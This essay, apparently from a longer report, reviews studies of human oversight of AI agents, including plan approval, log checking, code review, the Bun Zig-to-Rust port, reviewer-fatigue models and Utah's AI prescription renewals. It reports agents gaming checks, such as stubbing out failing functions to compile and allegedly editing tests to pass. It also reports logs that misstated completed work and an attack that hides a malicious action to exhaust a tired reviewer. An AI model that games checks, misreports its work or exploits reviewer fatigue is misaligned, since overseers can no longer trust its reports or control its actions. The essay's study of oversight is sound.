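He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan editing and step-by-step approval on 248 people recruited online. An agent helped them with six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or booking flights. It first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into one action. About half the participants could edit the plan and the rest could not. Within each half, some approved every action before the agent continued, while the agent ran on its own for the others, which made four groups of about 60.

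The experiment simulated the banks and airlines, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Those who approved actions could let the agent proceed, tell it what to change, or pick the action themselves and fill in the details. They picked the action themselves 445 times and told the agent what to change 254 times.

He et al. asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The agent's original plans were flawed in three tasks and correct in the other three.

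| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (no involvement) | Correct result with no involvement | Correct result with editing and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
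| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Users' trust hardly varied from task to task, while the agent's success rate without user involvement ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, trust was calibrated in 50% or 51% of cases in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored 50%, since three of them were good. The 127 people who could not edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones about 13% of the time and the correct ones about as often.

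The measure is somewhat unfair to them. The credit-card plan was flawed, but the agent still completed the payment correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is a clearer test because its plan could not work. The plan put the user's two trades into one step, but the agent performs only one action per step, so it made one trade and dropped the other. Nearly nine in ten participants in the fully automatic group trusted this plan.

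Editing raised the success rate here from zero to between 10% and 13%, because a user who split the step in two could get both trades. Few users repaired the plan, although a tutorial had taught them how to format one. Inactivity does not explain this, since 104 of the 121 people with editing rights changed at least one plan during the session. When the original plan was correct, as on the alarm task, editing could only make it worse. The success rate on that task was 95% and 89% in the two groups that left the plan alone, and 75% and 82% in the two that could edit it.

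Approving individual steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people approved each step, the share of correct results rose from 6% or less to just over 20%, though most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

Across all six tasks, the agent alone got 54% of results right. When people both edited the plan and approved the steps, 56% were right, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking part made the work more demanding for people and lowered their confidence in the stage they had worked on, but it did not reliably change how much they trusted the agent in general.

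He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. Every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People may also have missed the fault in the currency plan because the plan is wrong only under the rule of one action per step, so a reader has to remember the rule and check each line against it.

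A good plan does not guarantee a good result either. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the agent worked from a top-rated plan, and 235 still ended in a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the agent had filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. People who approve a plan but don't check how the agent carries it out will miss such errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers also treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

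People judged results somewhat better than plans. In the fully automatic group, only 11% distrusted the currency plan before the agent carried it out, but 48% distrusted the outcome afterwards. Half still trusted the outcome, although the transaction had failed.

The experiment has limits. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but its plans would presumably look at least as convincing, so there is little reason to expect people to spot the bad ones more easily. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the design cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality. Participants had no money of their own in the transactions, which may have made them less careful.

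### Checking a finished task

A person checking an agent's results has more evidence than one checking its plan, but she has to reconstruct what the agent did. Many agents provide a log of their steps to help with this, sometimes with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigated how well people find errors with such logs. It reports three studies using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

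In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could use all the program's controls. Working with the agent, they got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when listing a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 when calculating what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The study did not test the agent alone, so it is unclear how many errors the participants prevented.

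The mistakes were small, and some were easy to miss. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart when only two had been, and the participant believed it. A log is the agent's own account of its work, so a person who checks the answer against it may accept its errors. Participants did not always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent had strayed from the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

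Some of the errors were also a matter of opinion. One participant knew that one of the six recipes was missing but found five good enough. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. The share of errors that users catch in such tasks therefore depends on whose idea of a correct answer the researchers adopt.

The second study compared three designs for summarising a finished task. The researchers prepared each summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged wrong answers 23 times with each design. They were right nine times with the flowchart, 12 with the text summary and 15 with the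 specification.

Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations suggest another cause. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's procedure looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done themselves. The flowchart makes the procedure look orderly and hides the details where it went wrong. A plausible plan has much the same weakness. Participants spent longer with the specification, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for the other two designs, and went back to the full log more often to make sense of it.

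For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

To compare the displays, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread between observations:

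g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ the average with the old one, s the standard deviation, and J a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second reduction is an effect of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction.

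| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer, errors found | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Seconds per answer, all | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for time saved on errors found runs from a large benefit to a slight loss, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Each figure also includes several judgements from the same person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals indicate. All the participants had used AI agents before, and people who have not might do worse.

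Participants made 48 judgements with each display, so the difference between 73% and 77% is two judgements. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display.

The new display's effect on confidence may be worse for supervision. With the old display, average confidence was 3.64 among people who accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 among those who accepted a right one. An organisation could have used that difference, for example by sending every hesitant approval to a second reader. With the new display the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so people who missed an error were no longer less confident. The green ticks may have contributed, because they followed the agent's own log and appeared even beside requirements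 that the log wrongly recorded as fulfilled.

A catch rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is still far better than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, and participants rejected hardly any right answers. People who check finished work can evidently tell good from bad to some extent. However, these participants knew they were there to judge the answers, half of which were wrong, and they could repeat the search in their own browser, as many did. They also spent nearly four minutes on each answer. At that rate, one person working eight hours without a break could check about 130 results and would miss almost half of the wrong ones.

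### Three months of reading conversations

An hour-long laboratory study reveals little about checking as a regular job. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students discussed their exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors did asynchronous on-the-loop checking, reading the logs afterwards and commenting on how the assistant had behaved. The logs covered 2,493 interactions, far too many to follow live, and each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week.

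The workload was bearable, and tutors could decide how to approach it. They disliked the repetition, which made the task feel "like a chore", and being unsure whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments did not reach the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The researchers used them once, in week nine, to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints. Until then the tutors could observe and comment but not correct, so by Baum and Laux's test they barely counted as on the loop.

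The tutors also did not know exactly how the assistant should behave, and one admitted to judging the same thing in opposite ways in two different chats. Some asked for common guidance so that their judgements would be fair. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this problem, because somebody with authority over the assistant has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Without that decision, nobody can work out what share of the errors the tutors caught, and the study reports no catch rate.

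In week nine, the researchers also added features to the tutors' screen. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page where they could share odd or interesting ones with each other. All but one then rated their sense of mastery higher, and the remaining tutor's rating did not change. Tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. The study covered eight people and about three weeks of use, so it is better evidence of how the job feels than of which features work. It does suggest that on-the-loop checking has its own attention problem, even without approval prompts.

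Some tutors valued the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. This learning is otherwise welcome, but Faas and colleagues warn that the more of an overseer's knowledge comes from the system, the less independent her judgement of it will be.

### Trust among the people affected

Few people affected by an agent's decisions will see its plan or log, but they may be told that a human oversees it. Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that, in empirical studies, people tend to trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the human is not effective. His remark leaves open how large the effect is and which kinds of system it applies to.

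The finding is plausible, and it means an organisation can gain trust by announcing oversight, however many errors the overseer catches. Laux noted that businesses and governments want this trust because it predicts whether people will use a system. At least until there is a scandal, a bank that tells loan applicants "a member of staff reviews every decision" gains the same trust whether the reviewer checks each decision carefully or approves it without checking.

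Whether the trust is deserved depends on what share of errors the overseers catch, and applicants have no way of knowing that. In the experiments, people who had time and evidence to check finished answers caught about half the errors, while people who judged plans could hardly tell the flawed ones from the sound ones. An announcement that "a human is in the loop" could refer to either kind of check.

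Laux also described how easily an organisation can meet a formal requirement to instruct an overseer, by handing her two sheets of paper about bias and errors. To find out whether the instructions work, it would have to test how she behaves afterwards, which he acknowledged is slow and expensive. Publishing the results would give the public a better basis for trust than the mere presence of a person.

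### Whether supervision wears down the skill it needs

These experiments measure how well people check an agent today. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers will get worse at it the longer they do it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow the situation, which leaves them less prepared when the machine fails. The cases left to them are also the rare and difficult ones, which require the most skill.

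Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", and the accounts clerk can illustrate how this could happen. After ten years of matching invoices by hand, she knows which suppliers send two delivery notes and which discounts look wrong. Once the agent does the matching, she stops using this knowledge and gradually loses it. Her successor, hired to supervise the agent, never acquires it. Both can approve routine payments, but when the agent makes an unusual mistake, the company depends on judgement that the clerk has not used for years and her successor never developed.

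Skill loss differs from approval fatigue. A tired clerk recovers overnight, and fewer prompts would help her. But fewer prompts might make skill loss worse, since she would think about invoices even less often. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. This is evidence of fatigue within one session and has no bearing on skill over months.

The evidence for skill loss among people who oversee agents is thin, consisting mainly of interviews and personal accounts. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel "cognitively distant" from the code they must review and struggle to fix even simple problems in it. They also cite complaints that supervising a coding agent is stultifying. These reports are credible as descriptions of how the work feels, but they don't measure what the developers could do before they had agents or how many errors they catch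 now.

Other findings come from studies of related technology. Chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call the brain evidence initial, and writing an essay does not involve supervising an agent. Older research on automation covers operators who lose track of the situation when they move from doing a task to watching it. Their role is closer to supervising an agent, but they worked with different machines.

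The claim that supervising AI agents for a long time lowers the share of errors people catch is therefore an inference. To show it directly, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months, plant errors at intervals, and compare the overseers' catch rates with those of colleagues who still did the work by hand.

#### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the overseer's attention and skill from the start. Some of their remedies have the overseer think before seeing the agent's answer. A clerk checking an invoice might write down the total she expects, based on the order and the delivery note, before looking at the agent's figure. This keeps her in practice and guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Other remedies save her attention for decisions that need it, for instance by grouping related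 actions into one review or letting software check whatever requires no judgement.

Employers can provide breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular periods of work without AI. They can also drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading, and make sure an overseer does not profit from the output she approves. When an overseer misses a planted error, her employer can also use that result to give her a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

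The paper collects these measures but does not test them on people who supervise agents. Some would also cancel much of the saving from using an agent. If the clerk worked out every invoice herself before looking at the agent's figure, the company would pay for the matching twice. Doing this for one invoice in twenty is more realistic. With 1,000 transfers a day and two minutes per invoice, it would take 100 minutes a day. If ten of the day's transfers were wrong, she would see a wrong one about every two days. That is often enough to stay familiar with errors, but most of them would fall outside her sample.

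#### Objections

Mitchell and colleagues argue that tools are necessary but not enough on their own, because people need attention and critical judgement to use an explanation, and explanations can themselves create unwarranted trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports the second point, though it had 12 participants. A better display made them more confident in their mistakes and no better at finding errors.

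People might also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and expects the user to authorise them. They add that agents change too fast for people to catch up, which is possible but speculative. In the study by He and colleagues, participants with more experience of automatic assistants had slightly less calibrated trust in the agent's results, with a correlation of about −0.2. This is weak evidence against adaptation, and it compares different people at one moment, so it can't show how experience changes anyone over time.

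The most far-reaching objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make vigilant overseers unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that a common way of aligning them relies on human feedback. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed explanation and developers treat her approval as a sign of success, training will favour more such explanations, which give the next overseer even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not report any agent in which it has occurred.

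## Reviewing code when agents write most of it

Software companies had an approval step long before agents arrived. A colleague reads a developer's pull request, and the developer merges it into the shared code only after she approves it. Where the rules require her approval, she is in the loop. She also has better information than someone answering a permission prompt, because she sees the whole change and usually knows the project. But code review relies on reviewers keeping up with the code being written, and agents can write code faster than people can read it.

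### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed code review at a mid-sized business software company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, first Cursor and then mostly Claude Code.

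The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline, and by then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, since developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The researchers compared each developer with her own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated the gain at about 1.5 times. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

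The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The pull requests were also larger. The company coped mainly by handing review to software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
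| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares apply to that baseline, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

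The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comments roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had no more attention to give, though it does not prove that they skipped the code. They may have found nothing wrong, or the AI tools may have pointed out the obvious problems before they looked.

The study measures how long pull requests waited, not how long anyone spent reading them. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. So the AI-authored changes that people reviewed did not get less scrutiny than the others.

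Delays did get longer, though. Among merged pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and about 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the delay fell back in 2026 because fewer of them went to a person for a commented review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. It still has a code review process, but no person reviews those changes.

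Open-source projects show a similar gap in coverage, with more variation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any traces of agents appeared.

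*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without an explicit review. Developers who did not own any of the code submitted 67.5% of them, and projects approved these developers' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. When people wrote code without AI, developers who owned none of the code waited longer than core members. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

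### Why a flat revert rate proves little

Despite the thinner review, the company's usual quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the figures don't establish that review still worked.

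The merge rate is the weaker of the two signals, because a more lenient gate lets more through. Reverts come later and depend on at least three things:

R = d × (1 − c) × s

Here R is the number of reverts per proposed change, d the share of changes with a serious defect, c the share of those defects that reviewers catch, and s the share of surviving defects that developers notice and revert. In an invented example, 4% of changes are defective, reviewers catch half of the defects, and developers revert half of the rest, so R is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1%. If reviewers catch nothing and developers revert only a quarter of the defects, R is 0.04 × 1 × 0.25, which is also 1%, so the revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers stop catching defects.

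As agents write more of the code, s could fall. Fewer people have read the code, so fewer may recognise a fault in it. Agents also make repairs quick to write, which leaves less reason to revert the original change. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold as AI use accumulated, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. This fits a shift from reverting to repairing, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old or new defects because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

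They did run one check that is mildly reassuring. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was more active in the same repository but no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The check would miss fixes made by a colleague or after those two weeks.

The defect rate d may also have changed. If newer models write better code, or if developers used AI for safer changes, a flat revert rate could hide a fall in the catch rate. Or reviewers may never have caught many defects, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Only planting defects would measure the catch rate directly. The revert rate also misses security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works but that no colleague understands. Developers learn what their colleagues have built partly by reviewing code, and a team can lose this knowledge without a single revert.

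### From writing code to releasing it

If review and other human work hold agents back, the gains should shrink between written code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The gains shrank more steeply for agents that work alongside the developer, taken alone: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

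Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, steps that limit the whole process because nothing can replace them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. A standard production function shows what such a value implies. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, output is

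Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the code that AI helps to produce, H is the human work that follows, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises Y by 26%, and no amount of further code adds more than a fraction of a percentage point to that. The only way past the limit is to increase H or to automate it.

This does not show that review in particular is the bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare the launch, and a release may contain more changes than before. The comparison is observational, and the data exclude most software that companies build for their own use. But the pattern is consistent with what happened at the company that doubled its output, where work piled up waiting for people.

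### One engineer and a million lines

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a code change that nobody could have read in full. He created Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code and that Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had agents translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors of the kind Bun had often had. The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The change added 1,009,272 lines, so a person reading one line every second, day and night, would not have finished in those 11 days.

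Sumner was on the loop for nearly all of this. The agents saved their work to a separate copy of the code, and he monitored the output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He was in the loop once, when he approved the merge. The merge was very large, and he based his approval on several substitutes for reading the code.

The most important was Bun's test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, they made 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the full suite passed on all six platforms, and he says he confirmed that the tests ran and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

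Two AI reviewers also checked each piece of code before an agent saved it. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that code which compiled and looked plausible would free the same piece of memory twice. The Rust compiler also checked the code, and at one stage listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through.

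Sumner focused his own attention on the process. He spent about three hours with the model working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust, read the resulting guide himself, and tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. When agents told to make the code compile started replacing the failing functions with empty ones, he gave the reviewers a new rule to reject such workarounds instead of repairing the functions by hand. He also read a lot of code side by side in both languages, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching the discrepancies. This approach is close to anticipatory control, with some sampling to check whether it worked.

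By July, Sumner had counted 19 regressions, faults that the old version did not have, and all of them had been fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one kind of check in Zig runs in every version of a program, while the similar-looking one in Rust is removed from the version that users get, along with any code inside it. A person comparing the two files line by line might well have missed that too. The count includes only the faults that somebody found, so it has the same weakness as a revert rate.

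Sumner works for the company that sells the agent, and not everyone accepts his account. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that critics accused the developers of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that no tests were skipped or deleted doesn't rule this out, since tests can also be edited. The stable release took far longer than the translation, coming on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement that Sumner signed with four colleagues. The developer Tero Piirainen lists missed release dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. He counted 15,800 commits from Bun's own bot in one month, 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 pull requests still open.

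The port shows that one person can take responsibility for far more code than he can read if he has an unusually good way to check it. A translation can be checked against the old program, because the new one should do the same things. The approach should also work for other translations and for upgrades. It helps less with new features, which made up a large part of the added work at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Somebody must first decide how a new feature should behave, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each.

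### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people needed to approve agents' actions follows from four quantities:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, and a review takes two minutes. Reviewing every action would take 2,000 minutes of work each hour, enough to occupy about 33 people without a break. If only one action in ten goes to a person, the work falls to 200 minutes an hour, or about 3.3 people. Fan-out, the number of agents per reviewer, rises from 1.5 to 15.

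Staffing to the average is risky. With three reviewers, the company could handle 90 of the 100 escalated actions each hour, and 80 would be waiting after an eight-hour day. Agents waiting for approval would stand idle, and reviewers would come under pressure to click faster. Real agents also work in bursts. In the busiest hour of the Bun port they made 695 commits, and reviewing those alone, at two minutes each, would have taken about 23 people.

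The tenfold saving also has a drawback, because the nine actions in ten that nobody reviews go ahead, even if they are harmful. The overall catch rate is therefore the share of harmful actions that the company escalates multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate on those. If an automatic check escalates 80% of the harmful actions and reviewers stop 60% of those, the company stops 48%. Full review would stop 60%, provided that 33 people reading everything are as careful as 3.3 people reading a selection.

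### When more escalation lets more harm through

That proviso is the subject of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan. He models a single reviewer who tires as the number of reviews grows. Her reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action put in front of her, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions she has reviewed and C is her capacity. She catches everything up to C. After that her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, until it settles at 20%.

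An automatic check gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the check allows it or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Lowering the threshold means the check misses fewer dangerous actions, but it also sends the reviewer more harmless ones, which use up the attention she needs for the dangerous ones.

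An invented example shows the effect. An agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer's capacity is 25.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

When she reviews all 100 actions, her average reliability is only 56%, so she stops fewer dangerous ones than when she reviews 30. This result depends on how many of the dangerous actions the check includes in the 30. If it had included only five, she would have stopped about five, and reviewing all 100 would have stopped more.

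Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled himself, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scored the actions that simple rules could not decide.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

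In each case, the best share of actions to escalate is well over half, though less than all of them. The check was weak on these actions, and it could catch every dangerous one only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. So the results don't support escalating only one action in ten with a check of this quality.

Attackers could also exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a check that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the check escalates only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, then starts to succeed too.

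Turan acknowledges that his study had no human participants and that he assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, from which the main result follows directly. He also credits earlier researchers with the idea of a reviewer who tires. His assumption about fatigue has some support, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But they missed most of them even when fresh, whereas the reviewer in Turan's model starts out perfect and, unlike real reviewers, never takes a break to recover.

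In the model, a company can raise the limit on oversight by hiring more reviewers or giving them more time. Escalating more actions makes the company less safe only if it does neither. In the invented example, four reviewers checking 25 actions each would stop all ten dangerous ones.

Turan also used three language models to simulate reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and had each one label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. A company has to settle that kind of disagreement before it can say which actions need a person's attention.

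### What oversight costs a bank

Human attention on this scale is expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in Singapore's *The Business Times*, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The author, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, uses this figure to argue that banks should reserve human approval for risky cases.

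The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for executives, and covers only the costs that rise with each run of the agent. McKinsey says that tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, "frequently" make up another 20 to 25% of these costs for such an agent. Cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent count as fixed costs, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey cites its own analysis and work with clients but names no bank and gives no sample size or method, so its figures are better described as estimates than as findings.

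Oversight takes this large a share even though people review only a few cases. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs when agents onboard new bank customers. If the 70 to 75% share applies to that work, and oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of reviews, reviewing every run would raise a bank's variable costs to roughly four to eight times their current level.

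A high share does not show careful oversight, because it would also rise if tokens became cheaper and reviewers worked exactly as before. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. This would save money, but whether it is safe depends on how many errors reviewers now catch, and McKinsey gives no figure for that.

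## AI prescription renewals in Utah: from approval to sampling

Utah set out in writing how physicians would stop approving each of an AI agent's prescription renewals, whereas developers who stopped approving Claude Code's commands did so informally, with no record of what their approvals had caught. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI agent renews prescriptions, and announced the scheme on 6 January 2026. Under the agreement, physicians first approve every renewal, then check every renewal after the agent has issued it, and finally check only a sample. Moving to each new stage depends, at least on paper, on good results in the one before.

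### What the agent may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties have signed, although it is still titled a draft. The agreement covers Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of 192 listed drugs. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes vitamins, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

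A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The agent compares the photo with the dispensing records in Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can extend the prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

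The agent must escalate a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is complex, so it decides which cases are simple enough to handle alone. Once physicians stop reviewing every case, an error in that decision can keep a difficult case from reaching them.

The agent relies on the dispensing records and the patient's account, and usually has no access to her medical file. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Office acknowledged that a file might show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy, or a drug that a hospital stopped last week although the prescription still looks active. The Office argued that the list excludes the drugs for which such information matters most. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and five statins, because the memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a file.

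### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the agent has issued it | On the loop, asynchronous |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | On the loop for the sample, out of the loop for the rest |

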